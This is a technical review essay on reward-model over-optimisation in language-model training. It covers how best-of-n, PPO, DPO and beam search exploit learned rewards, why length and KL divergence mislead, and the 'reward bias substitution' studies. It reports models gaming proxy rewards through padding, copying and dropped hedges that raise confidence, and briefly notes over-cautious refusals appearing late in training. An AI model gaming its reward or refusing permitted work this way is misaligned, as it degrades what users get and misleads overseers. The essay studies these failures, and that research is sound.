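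The same scorer can push length in both directions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes searches in which a process reward model chose among reasoning steps for competition mathematics problems. Beam search beat best-of-n with small budgets. On the easier problems, however, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256 candidates, while best-of-n did not. Some of the over-optimised solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The paper gives examples but no counts, so the average length may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. When both kinds of solution occur, average length could stay flat even though the search has lowered accuracy.

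Penalising length does not remove the problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted from the reward for every token. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

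Reward models penalise phrases that express doubt. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding such a phrase to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A length penalty could plausibly add to the pressure on a language model to drop these phrases, because they use extra tokens.

Neither shorter nor longer outputs are in themselves a sign of trouble. When Singhal and colleagues trained on the balanced Stack reward, answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 and won 57% of comparisons against answers from the standard reward, which averaged 257 tokens.

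Whether over-optimisation lengthens or shortens outputs therefore depends on what the reward favours. A reward learned from TL;DR favours longer summaries with more copying, so the long summaries from wide beams are at least the kind of error it would encourage. A stronger test would be to tune a summariser on pairs in which people preferred the shorter summary, and then widen the beam. If its outputs still became much longer, a learned preference for length could not be the cause, and copying or length normalisation would be more likely. If they became shorter, the result would be harder to interpret, because plain likelihood search also shortens outputs.

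## How scaling-law studies measure over-optimisation and length

The beam-search researchers treated rapid length growth as a sign of over-optimisation partly because earlier studies had linked the two. The best-known of those studies, by Gao and colleagues, does not measure length, but a later study of DPO and similar methods does. In that later study, the learned reward followed length most closely in models that had moved least from the reference model. Both studies plot quality against KL divergence, which depends on output length.

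### A gold reward that researchers can compute

Asking people to rate outputs at dozens of levels of optimisation would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. Their gold reward was the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

The researchers used a language model to generate pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, then labelled each pair by which answer the gold model scored higher. They kept 10% of these 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

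### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's gold reward is set to zero. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. A larger α means a bigger early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

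| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Position of the peak (d) | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back to zero (d) | α/β | exp(α/β) |

A caption in the paper gives the maximum best-of-n score as α/2β, but that is the position of the peak. Its height is α²/4β.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues treated the upper limit log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence:

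| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values). The gold reward then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n therefore over-optimises slowly, and a study that stopped at 100 samples would miss the decline.

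The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence when optimised against the same proxy.

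PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Length as an example of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues discuss length only when they sort possible causes of over-optimisation into four kinds of Goodhart effect, a classification they take from Manheim and Garrabrant.

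Regressional Goodhart is the effect described in the previous section, the selection of outputs whose proxy reward is inflated by noise. If the noise is independent of the gold reward, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy reward is a gain in the gold reward, so this effect alone cannot make quality fall.

The first example about length is causal Goodhart. Suppose informative answers are both longer and better. A proxy may learn to reward length, and selection then makes answers longer but not more informative. The extra length is wasted, but it doesn't necessarily lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect the resulting curve to look much like the one for regressional Goodhart.

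Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. In the researchers' hypothetical example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, even though this stops being true beyond some length. The researchers expect extremal effects to cause most of the decline in gold reward, but they did not test which features of the outputs were responsible.

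They don't link length to adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, and they consider their models too weak to do this.

Both of the study's examples about length are hypothetical. Its only observation about length is in a footnote, where the researchers say that optimised models in other experiments with InstructGPT prompts gave very long answers even when a short one would be better. They call this "a real issue" but give no figures. The study does not plot length against KL, and it mentions beam search only in a list of future work, as a variant of best-of-n.

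The paper does print best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters. The word counts below are approximate:

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Words | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | 49 | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 9 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
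| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 14 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 22 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 21 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 25 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The longest answer comes from the model without selection. Length then falls to two words and rises again, while the proxy reward increases throughout. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions do not follow the average trend, so the table is weak evidence about length in general. It also shows a weakness of the gold model, which scores the pothole answer above the correct one, a sponge.

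The proxies learn from the gold model's choices, so if the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies will too. Padding would then raise both scores and count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their method cannot detect differences between the gold model and human preferences. Singhal and colleagues found strong length biases in other reward models of the period, so Gao and colleagues' study may have missed over-optimisation in which length is the main fault.

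### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended this work to methods that train directly on comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three compute the margin m between the implicit rewards of the two answers in a pair, but they use different loss functions:

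| Method | Loss | Effect when m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Still pushes the margin up, but weakly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pushes the margin back down |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | No effect |

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, using seven values of β for each method. A smaller β gives a model a larger KL budget. They evaluated each model at the end of training and at four earlier points. The gold reward was each model's win rate when GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

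Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The smallest models reached high KL values and over-optimised almost at once, while the largest were less prone to over-optimisation. IPO kept KL lower than the other methods, and the largest IPO models showed little or no decline. With large KL budgets, models did best after only a quarter of the training data. A second language model, Gemma2 2B, showed a similar pattern on a dataset of chatbot conversations. Training with a length penalty did not remove the decline.

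Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

The DPO experiments also differ from those of Gao and colleagues in what they hold fixed, although the curves look similar. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed while increasing optimisation against it. Each DPO model has its own implicit reward, so each point on the newer curves has a different proxy. A falling win rate could mean that a model has exploited its learned reward, or that further training has made the learned reward worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods. Widening the beam on a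 single tuned model is closer to Gao and colleagues' set-up, because the implicit reward does not change.

The researchers' proposed explanation for the decline could apply to very long outputs. The loss depends only on answers in the training pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first and second. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the tuned model does too. The tuned model can reach that minimum by splitting its probability between them or by giving nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved much of the probability to sequences outside the training data.

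No preference comparison directly limits the probability of an output many times longer than any training summary. Preference tuning could therefore make very long summaries more likely even if people had shown no preference for length.

### The reward follows length most closely at small KL budgets

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also tested how closely the implicit reward follows length. They sampled summaries of held-out posts from each tuned model and fitted the regression

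log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = γ|y| + error

The log-ratio on the left side is the implicit reward divided by β, |y| is the length of the summary, and γ is the average increase in the log-ratio per token. For each model they calculated R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that length completely determines the implicit reward.

The fit was much closer for the 1-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones. It was also closer at smaller KL budgets for every model size. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies first on simple features of the data, such as length.

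These two results conflict on whether reliance on length is a warning sign of over-optimisation. Across model sizes it appears to be, since the smallest models have both the highest R² and the earliest decline. But within a given size, R² is highest for the models with the smallest KL budgets, which are the least heavily optimised. If reliance on length were simply a mark of heavy optimisation, R² should rise with the budget.

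R² may be the wrong quantity for this purpose, though. It measures how much of the variation length explains, and the effect of each extra token can grow while that share falls. In an invented example, summary lengths have a standard deviation of 20 tokens in both models:

| | Small KL budget | Large KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in log-ratio per token (γ) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Variation due to length (standard deviation) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
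| Other variation (standard deviation) | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| R² | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The log-ratio rises five times as fast with length in the second model, but its R² is less than half as large. The researchers report R² for each model but not γ, so their results do not rule this out. Multiplying γ by β would give the increase in implicit reward per token, which could be compared between models with different β.

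The regression also uses ordinary random samples, so it can show how the implicit reward varies among summaries of typical length, but a wide beam may return outputs far longer than any of them.

### KL grows with the number of tokens

Length also affects the horizontal axis of these graphs. The KL divergence between two language models is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) sets out. The sum includes the choice to produce the end token. It therefore equals the average length multiplied by the average divergence per token:

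KL(π ‖ π₀) = average length × average KL per token

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses this relationship to show that the square root of KL, which is the d in the fitted curves, grows with the square root of length when the per-token divergence is fixed.

Suppose two tuned models both differ from the reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token. The first writes 50-token outputs, for a total KL of 2.5 nats, and the second writes 200-token outputs, for a total of 10 nats. On the invented best-of-n curve, which peaks at 4 nats, the first model would be to the left of the peak and the second far to the right. A graph of quality against total KL therefore cannot show whether the second model was optimised harder or just writes longer outputs.

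A change in length alone can also increase KL divergence. If a reference model ends its output with probability 0.05 at every position, and a tuned model differs only in using a probability of 0.01, the average output grows from 20 tokens to 100, counting the end token. The divergence is about 0.025 nats per position, or 2.5 nats in total, about the same as for best-of-31 sampling, so a fivefold increase in length requires only a modest KL divergence.

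Because implicit reward is summed over tokens, it could correlate with length even if the tuned model had no preference for length. For two similar models, the log-ratio of a sampled token has a mean equal to the per-token KL and a variance of about twice that. If tokens vary independently and summaries average 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, R² would be about 0.02 at 0.8 nats of total KL and 0.20 at 8 nats. This baseline rises with KL, whereas the measured R² was higher at smaller KL budgets. Summing over tokens therefore does not explain why implicit reward correlates so strongly with length in lightly tuned models, which makes the researchers' explanation more plausible.

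Dividing KL by length would remove its direct dependence on length, but adding predictable text, on which both models agree, would then lower the average and make the model look less optimised. Lu and colleagues rejected a similar average when they developed SamPO because it averaged out the differences between tokens.

The KL formula for best-of-n depends only on n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it can far exceed the true KL. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

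Short answers are more likely to repeat across samples, so the formula tends to overstate KL most for prompts that need only a few words. Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap between the formula and the true KL by about 20 samples for questions such as the capital of France. The error shifts points along the KL axis but doesn't change the number of samples at which quality peaks.

### Why KL does not measure how hard a beam search optimises

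An ordinary beam search without random sampling returns the same output every time. Its output distribution gives that output a probability of 1, so the definition of KL reduces to

KL = 1 × log [1 / π₀(y | x)] = −log π₀(y | x)

If a decoder always returns the same output for a prompt, its KL from the reference model is that output's total surprisal under the reference model. In the German–English example from the section on likelihood search, a 30-token translation has a surprisal of 12 nats. A decoder that always returns that translation therefore has a higher KL than best-of-60,000, even if it is greedy and the model has had no preference tuning.

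The measure can also rank outputs misleadingly. In the invented copying example, a 100-token copy of the prompt had a surprisal of 5.7 nats, and a fresh 30-token summary had a surprisal of 37 nats. If the reference model assigns the same surprisals, replacing the summary with the copy more than triples the length but reduces KL by 31 nats. On the usual graph, the decoder would appear to have optimised much less.

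For a DPO-trained model, the definition of the implicit reward splits this total into two parts:

−log π₀(y | x) = implicit reward / β − log π(y | x)

The last term, including its minus sign, is the output's surprisal under the tuned model. A wider beam that ranks by plain log-probability usually reduces this surprisal, so KL can fall even as the implicit reward rises. Suppose β is 0.1 and the greedy summary has an implicit reward of 1.0 and a surprisal of 40 nats. Its KL from the reference is then 1.0/0.1 + 40 = 50 nats. If a wider beam finds a summary with a reward of 1.5 and a surprisal of 30 nats, its KL is 1.5/0.1 + 30 = 45 nats.

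Other searches that select text during writing depend on length more directly. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper limits on KL for a method that generates several candidate blocks of 16 tokens, keeps the best and continues from there. They are far higher than the limits for choosing among the same number of complete answers:

| Candidates | Choosing among blocks (nats) | Choosing among complete answers (nats) |
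|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.84 |

The first column of limits is about 15 times the second, which suggests that a typical answer had about 15 blocks, or 240 tokens. An answer twice as long would have twice the limit with the same number of candidates. Although these are limits rather than measurements, they show that how much a stepwise search can change a model's outputs depends on answer length as well as the number of candidates.

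The implicit reward of the selected outputs would be a better axis for beam search, as the proxy reward was for comparing best-of-n with PPO. Reporting length separately would then show whether longer outputs are worse than shorter ones with the same learned reward.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. They model answers as random draws with normally distributed gold rewards, and prove that the average gain over the reference model cannot exceed

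σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. When the budget is small, K determines the limit, so the limit rises in proportion to d. This matches the first part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best.

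The limit rises very slowly with more data. The largest possible value of p is 1, which gives:

| Comparisons | Largest useful budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2σ |

Using 500 times as much data raises the largest possible gain by 37%. Each doubling adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful budget.

This limit, which describes the best result achievable with the data, levels off and never falls, unlike the earlier curves. Aouad and colleagues' proofs use an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. The average proxy and gold rewards are then always equal, so over-optimisation cannot occur. On this account, limited data explains why gains stop, but quality falls only if the proxy makes poor use of its data.

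The researchers tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for linear growth in M. The rule also held when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

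The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Choosing among 8,192 answers corresponds to only 8 nats of KL divergence under the usual formula, so the true peaks for the largest datasets may lie beyond the range the researchers tested.

This work shows that no single KL value marks the point where optimisation becomes excessive, because the safe KL budget depends on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on. But it leaves the problem with length unsolved, because it limits answers to 1,024 tokens, does not report how their length changes with selection, and calculates KL from the number of samples, as Gao and colleagues do. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers who try to correct a bias in a reward model report how length,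 confidence and flattery change under optimisation. Scaling-law studies could report the same changes at each level of selection.

The dependence on data also suggests a test for beam search. Researchers could tune several copies of a summariser on different numbers of comparisons and find the beam width at which each copy's summaries become much longer and worse. If the search is exploiting errors that come from limited preference data, this decline should begin at wider beams for models tuned on more comparisons. If length normalisation or a general tendency to copy is responsible, the amount of preference data should make little difference.

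## Whether length alone accounts for the loss of quality

When outputs get longer and worse together, length alone may cause the loss of quality (the length-only claim). Heavy optimisation may instead cause both, while length itself does no harm (the common-cause claim). Or the learned reward may overrate several features, such as length, copied text and a confident tone, each of which causes part of the loss (the several-features claim).

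The claims make different predictions when researchers hold length fixed or change nothing else:

| Claim | Cut a long output to normal length | Optimise hard under a length limit | Pad a good short output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Quality returns | No loss | Quality falls |
| Common cause | Output stays poor | Full loss remains | No effect |
| Several features | Some quality returns | Some loss remains, through other features | Quality falls somewhat |

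Cutting text from an output removes content as well as length. If that text is a copied passage, quality could recover even though the length itself did no harm.

### The case for length alone

Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding only length produced about the same gains as using a learned reward. If optimisation mostly makes outputs longer, the added length could also account for most of the loss of quality.

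Training with DPO lengthens outputs far beyond what the preference data would suggest. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR and a set of dialogues from Anthropic. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. For the dialogues, the averages were 79.6 and 75.7. The tuned models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made them longer still.

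To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted α for every token from the reward that DPO is meant to recover. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty adds one term to the margin between the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂:

margin = implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂ + α(|y₁| − |y₂|)

Both implicit rewards are zero when training starts, so ordinary DPO gives every pair's update a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.05, a pair whose preferred answer is 20 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1.0 and a weight of 0.27, while a pair whose preferred answer is 20 tokens shorter starts with a weight of 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which a preference for length cannot explain the choice.

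On the dialogues, with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With a length penalty, answers hardly grew longer and the win rate improved steadily over two passes. The final penalised model won more often than the final ordinary one, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

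A comparison at equal average length supports the same conclusion. Penalised models with β = 0.05 produced answers about as long as those of ordinary models with β = 0.5. Although they had moved further from the reference model, their win rates were higher by almost 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Over this range, more optimisation did no visible harm when average length stayed the same. Liu and colleagues also report that their shorter outputs performed better, and conclude that earlier methods "overemphasized length at the expense of quality".

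The TL;DR results are less favourable when β stays the same. At β = 0.05, two strengths of penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% and 44%, according to Lamparth and colleagues' reading of Park and colleagues' graph. With 256 posts in each condition, the 11-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although Park and colleagues describe the change as not statistically significant. GPT-4 was the judge, and its bias towards long answers may account for some of the drop.

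### Over-optimisation with a length penalty

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used the same length penalty to test more directly whether length alone accounts for the loss of quality. They trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without the penalty. In both cases, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and they write that the penalty "might even exacerbate" over-optimisation. At small KL budgets, the penalised models won less often than the unpenalised ones. They conclude that length is not the only feature that training can exploit.

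This conclusion would follow if the penalty had held length fixed, but a penalty only puts a price on each token. Suppose again that an extra token raises the learned reward by s and has a surprisal of h nats under the reference model. In a model that has fully optimised the penalised objective, adding the token changes β times the output's log-probability by

s − α − βh

With the invented values used earlier, s = 0.1 and h = 1.5, extra tokens give a net gain when β is below 0.067 if there is no length penalty. A penalty of α = 0.05 lowers that threshold to 0.033. The penalty therefore delays lengthening until the KL budget is larger, and quality also declines at larger budgets.

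The implicit reward of penalised models still rises with the length of their own outputs. On answers from the preference data, Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length, and a negative one under a strong penalty. On the models' own outputs, however, length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues found a share of 19 to 37% in eleven of twelve penalised settings from the same work. Some correlation would arise anyway, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Even so, a penalty that looks effective on the training data may be much less effective on the model's own outputs.

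In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' result, the shortfall at small KL budgets may come from the judge, since the penalised models did better after a correction for length. The decline at large budgets is stronger evidence against the claim that length alone accounts for the loss of quality, because a judge that favours long answers would not normally give lower scores to longer ones. But the graph shows only KL divergence and win rate, so we can't tell from it whether the penalised models' summaries had also grown by then.

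A penalty on a separate reward model has had a similar result. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and a length penalty. The win rate still declined late in training. The remaining fault appeared to be over-cautious refusals, which the penalty does not discourage, though the evidence for this was examples rather than counts.

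Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the reward model itself. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, did this in two ways before training a 7-billion-parameter model on WebGPT questions with PPO. One reward model learned from data balanced for length. The other, called ODIN, had separate outputs for length and quality, and training used only the quality score. GPT-4o compared the results with answers from a model trained on an ordinary reward:

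| Reward | Average length (tokens) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |

Answers averaged 198 tokens before PPO. The balanced reward made them much shorter than that and probably removed useful content. The ODIN result is more informative because it saved 55 tokens per answer with almost no change in judged quality. If those tokens had seriously harmed quality, removing them should have improved it, unless the judge's preference for longer answers cancelled out the benefit. Bu and colleagues add that models do not exploit length in every combination of model and dataset.

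### When a penalty shortens outputs and quality still falls

Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment, mentioned earlier, shows a loss of quality that cannot come from longer outputs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Each group had four answers of up to 256 tokens. The reward was

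reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The scores came from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each value for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points of reward.

All twelve models and the original were then tested on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the models also had to estimate how likely their answers were to be correct.

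| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
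| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Accuracy, confidence and calibration error all barely changed when training used no penalty. The results at λ = 4 are close to the margin of error, and the last row shows no clear trend. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

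Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for what happens when correcting one bias in a reward shifts optimisation pressure onto another. If a reward penalises length but also favours confident answers, dropping a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" would raise the reward both by saving tokens and by making the answer sound surer.

The name only partly fits the results. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 of those came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. Dropping hedges does not by itself make a model's answers less accurate. Perhaps a model pushed to be brief answers before working through the relevant facts, in which case brevity would directly reduce accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained models' rewards had come to depend more on confidence. They used one language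 model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about long outputs. The outputs of its unpenalised models grew by only 12 tokens and their measured quality did not fall, so a penalty had no length-related decline to correct.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the substitution

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They may measure how often the model ranks the better answer first, or whether its scores still correlate with length. The researchers prove that no such measurement can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developers know every answer's true quality.

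The proof rests on a small example. Suppose a reward is the sum of three features, length, confidence and true quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. A correction removes length from the sum. If the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution, KL-penalised tuning raises the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, divided by β. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes another feature's average by

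−(its covariance with length) / β

With β = 1, four reference models give four outcomes. The table adapts the researchers' example by making confident answers shorter, as in their experiment:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
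| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the audit answers are the same in every row, so any score developers calculate from them is the same too. Only the correlations in the reference model's outputs differ, and the audit answers contain no information about those.

The proof assumes that the audit answers come from a source other than the reference model. If they come from the reference model, developers can reweight them to estimate what tuning will do, but the estimate is unreliable when tuning favours answers that the reference model rarely writes. The researchers therefore recommend measuring changes in the outputs after optimisation.

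Lamparth and colleagues found an example of the gap in best-of-64 selection. Post-hoc reward calibration, a published method, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Averaged over five reward models, this cut the absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.065 to −0.138, so selection now favoured short answers. The answers selected with calibrated scores won 48.2% of length-corrected comparisons against those selected with uncalibrated scores.

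### Over-optimised summaries of fewer than 48 tokens

The clearest evidence against the length-only claim predates DPO. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected the TL;DR comparisons that later studies reused. They defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, and kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on quality.

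"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes a series of summarisers trained with PPO against an early version of its reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. People then compared the results with the original human-written summaries, and their preferences served as the gold reward. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation became over-optimisation, as people's preference for the summaries fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted quality went with lower actual quality.

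Length can explain little of the loss of quality. Preferred summaries in the dataset average about 38 tokens, so the 48-token limit allows them to grow by only about a quarter. Ten extra tokens could hardly turn a good summary into one that people reject. With little room for longer text, optimisation changed the wording instead. The most heavily optimised model reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting model, which is at least 5.2 nats per token over at most 48 tokens. A typical token was therefore about 180 times as probable under the tuned model as under the starting model.

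At ordinary levels of optimisation, length accounted for about a third of the advantage that the largest summariser trained on human feedback had over one trained only on examples. After a correction for length, people still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than without the correction. The reward model also overrated length. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the new version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human raters.

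A reward model with a known length bias can be over-optimised in ways that barely involve length. Length alone therefore can't explain every loss of quality, but this doesn't show what happened in the beam-search experiment. Reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of 250 is an extreme case, and a wide beam may fail in a different way.

### The judge's own length bias

Most later studies replaced human raters with a language model, whose bias towards longer answers complicates every comparison between long and short outputs. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this bias on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They prompted the baseline model to be either concise or detailed and scored the results against its ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3%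 when detailed, compared with 50% by definition for its ordinary answers.

A detailed answer may contain more useful information, so not all of that range is bias. But if one line of instructions can move a benchmark score by 41 points, the benchmark mostly measures how its users write prompts.

Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

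σ( θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + instruction effect )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each additional token has less effect. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researchers set Δ to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

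Suppose the model effect θ is −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 1.0 and the instruction effect is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.76 and the win rate is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

In the test with the concise and detailed versions, the correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07).

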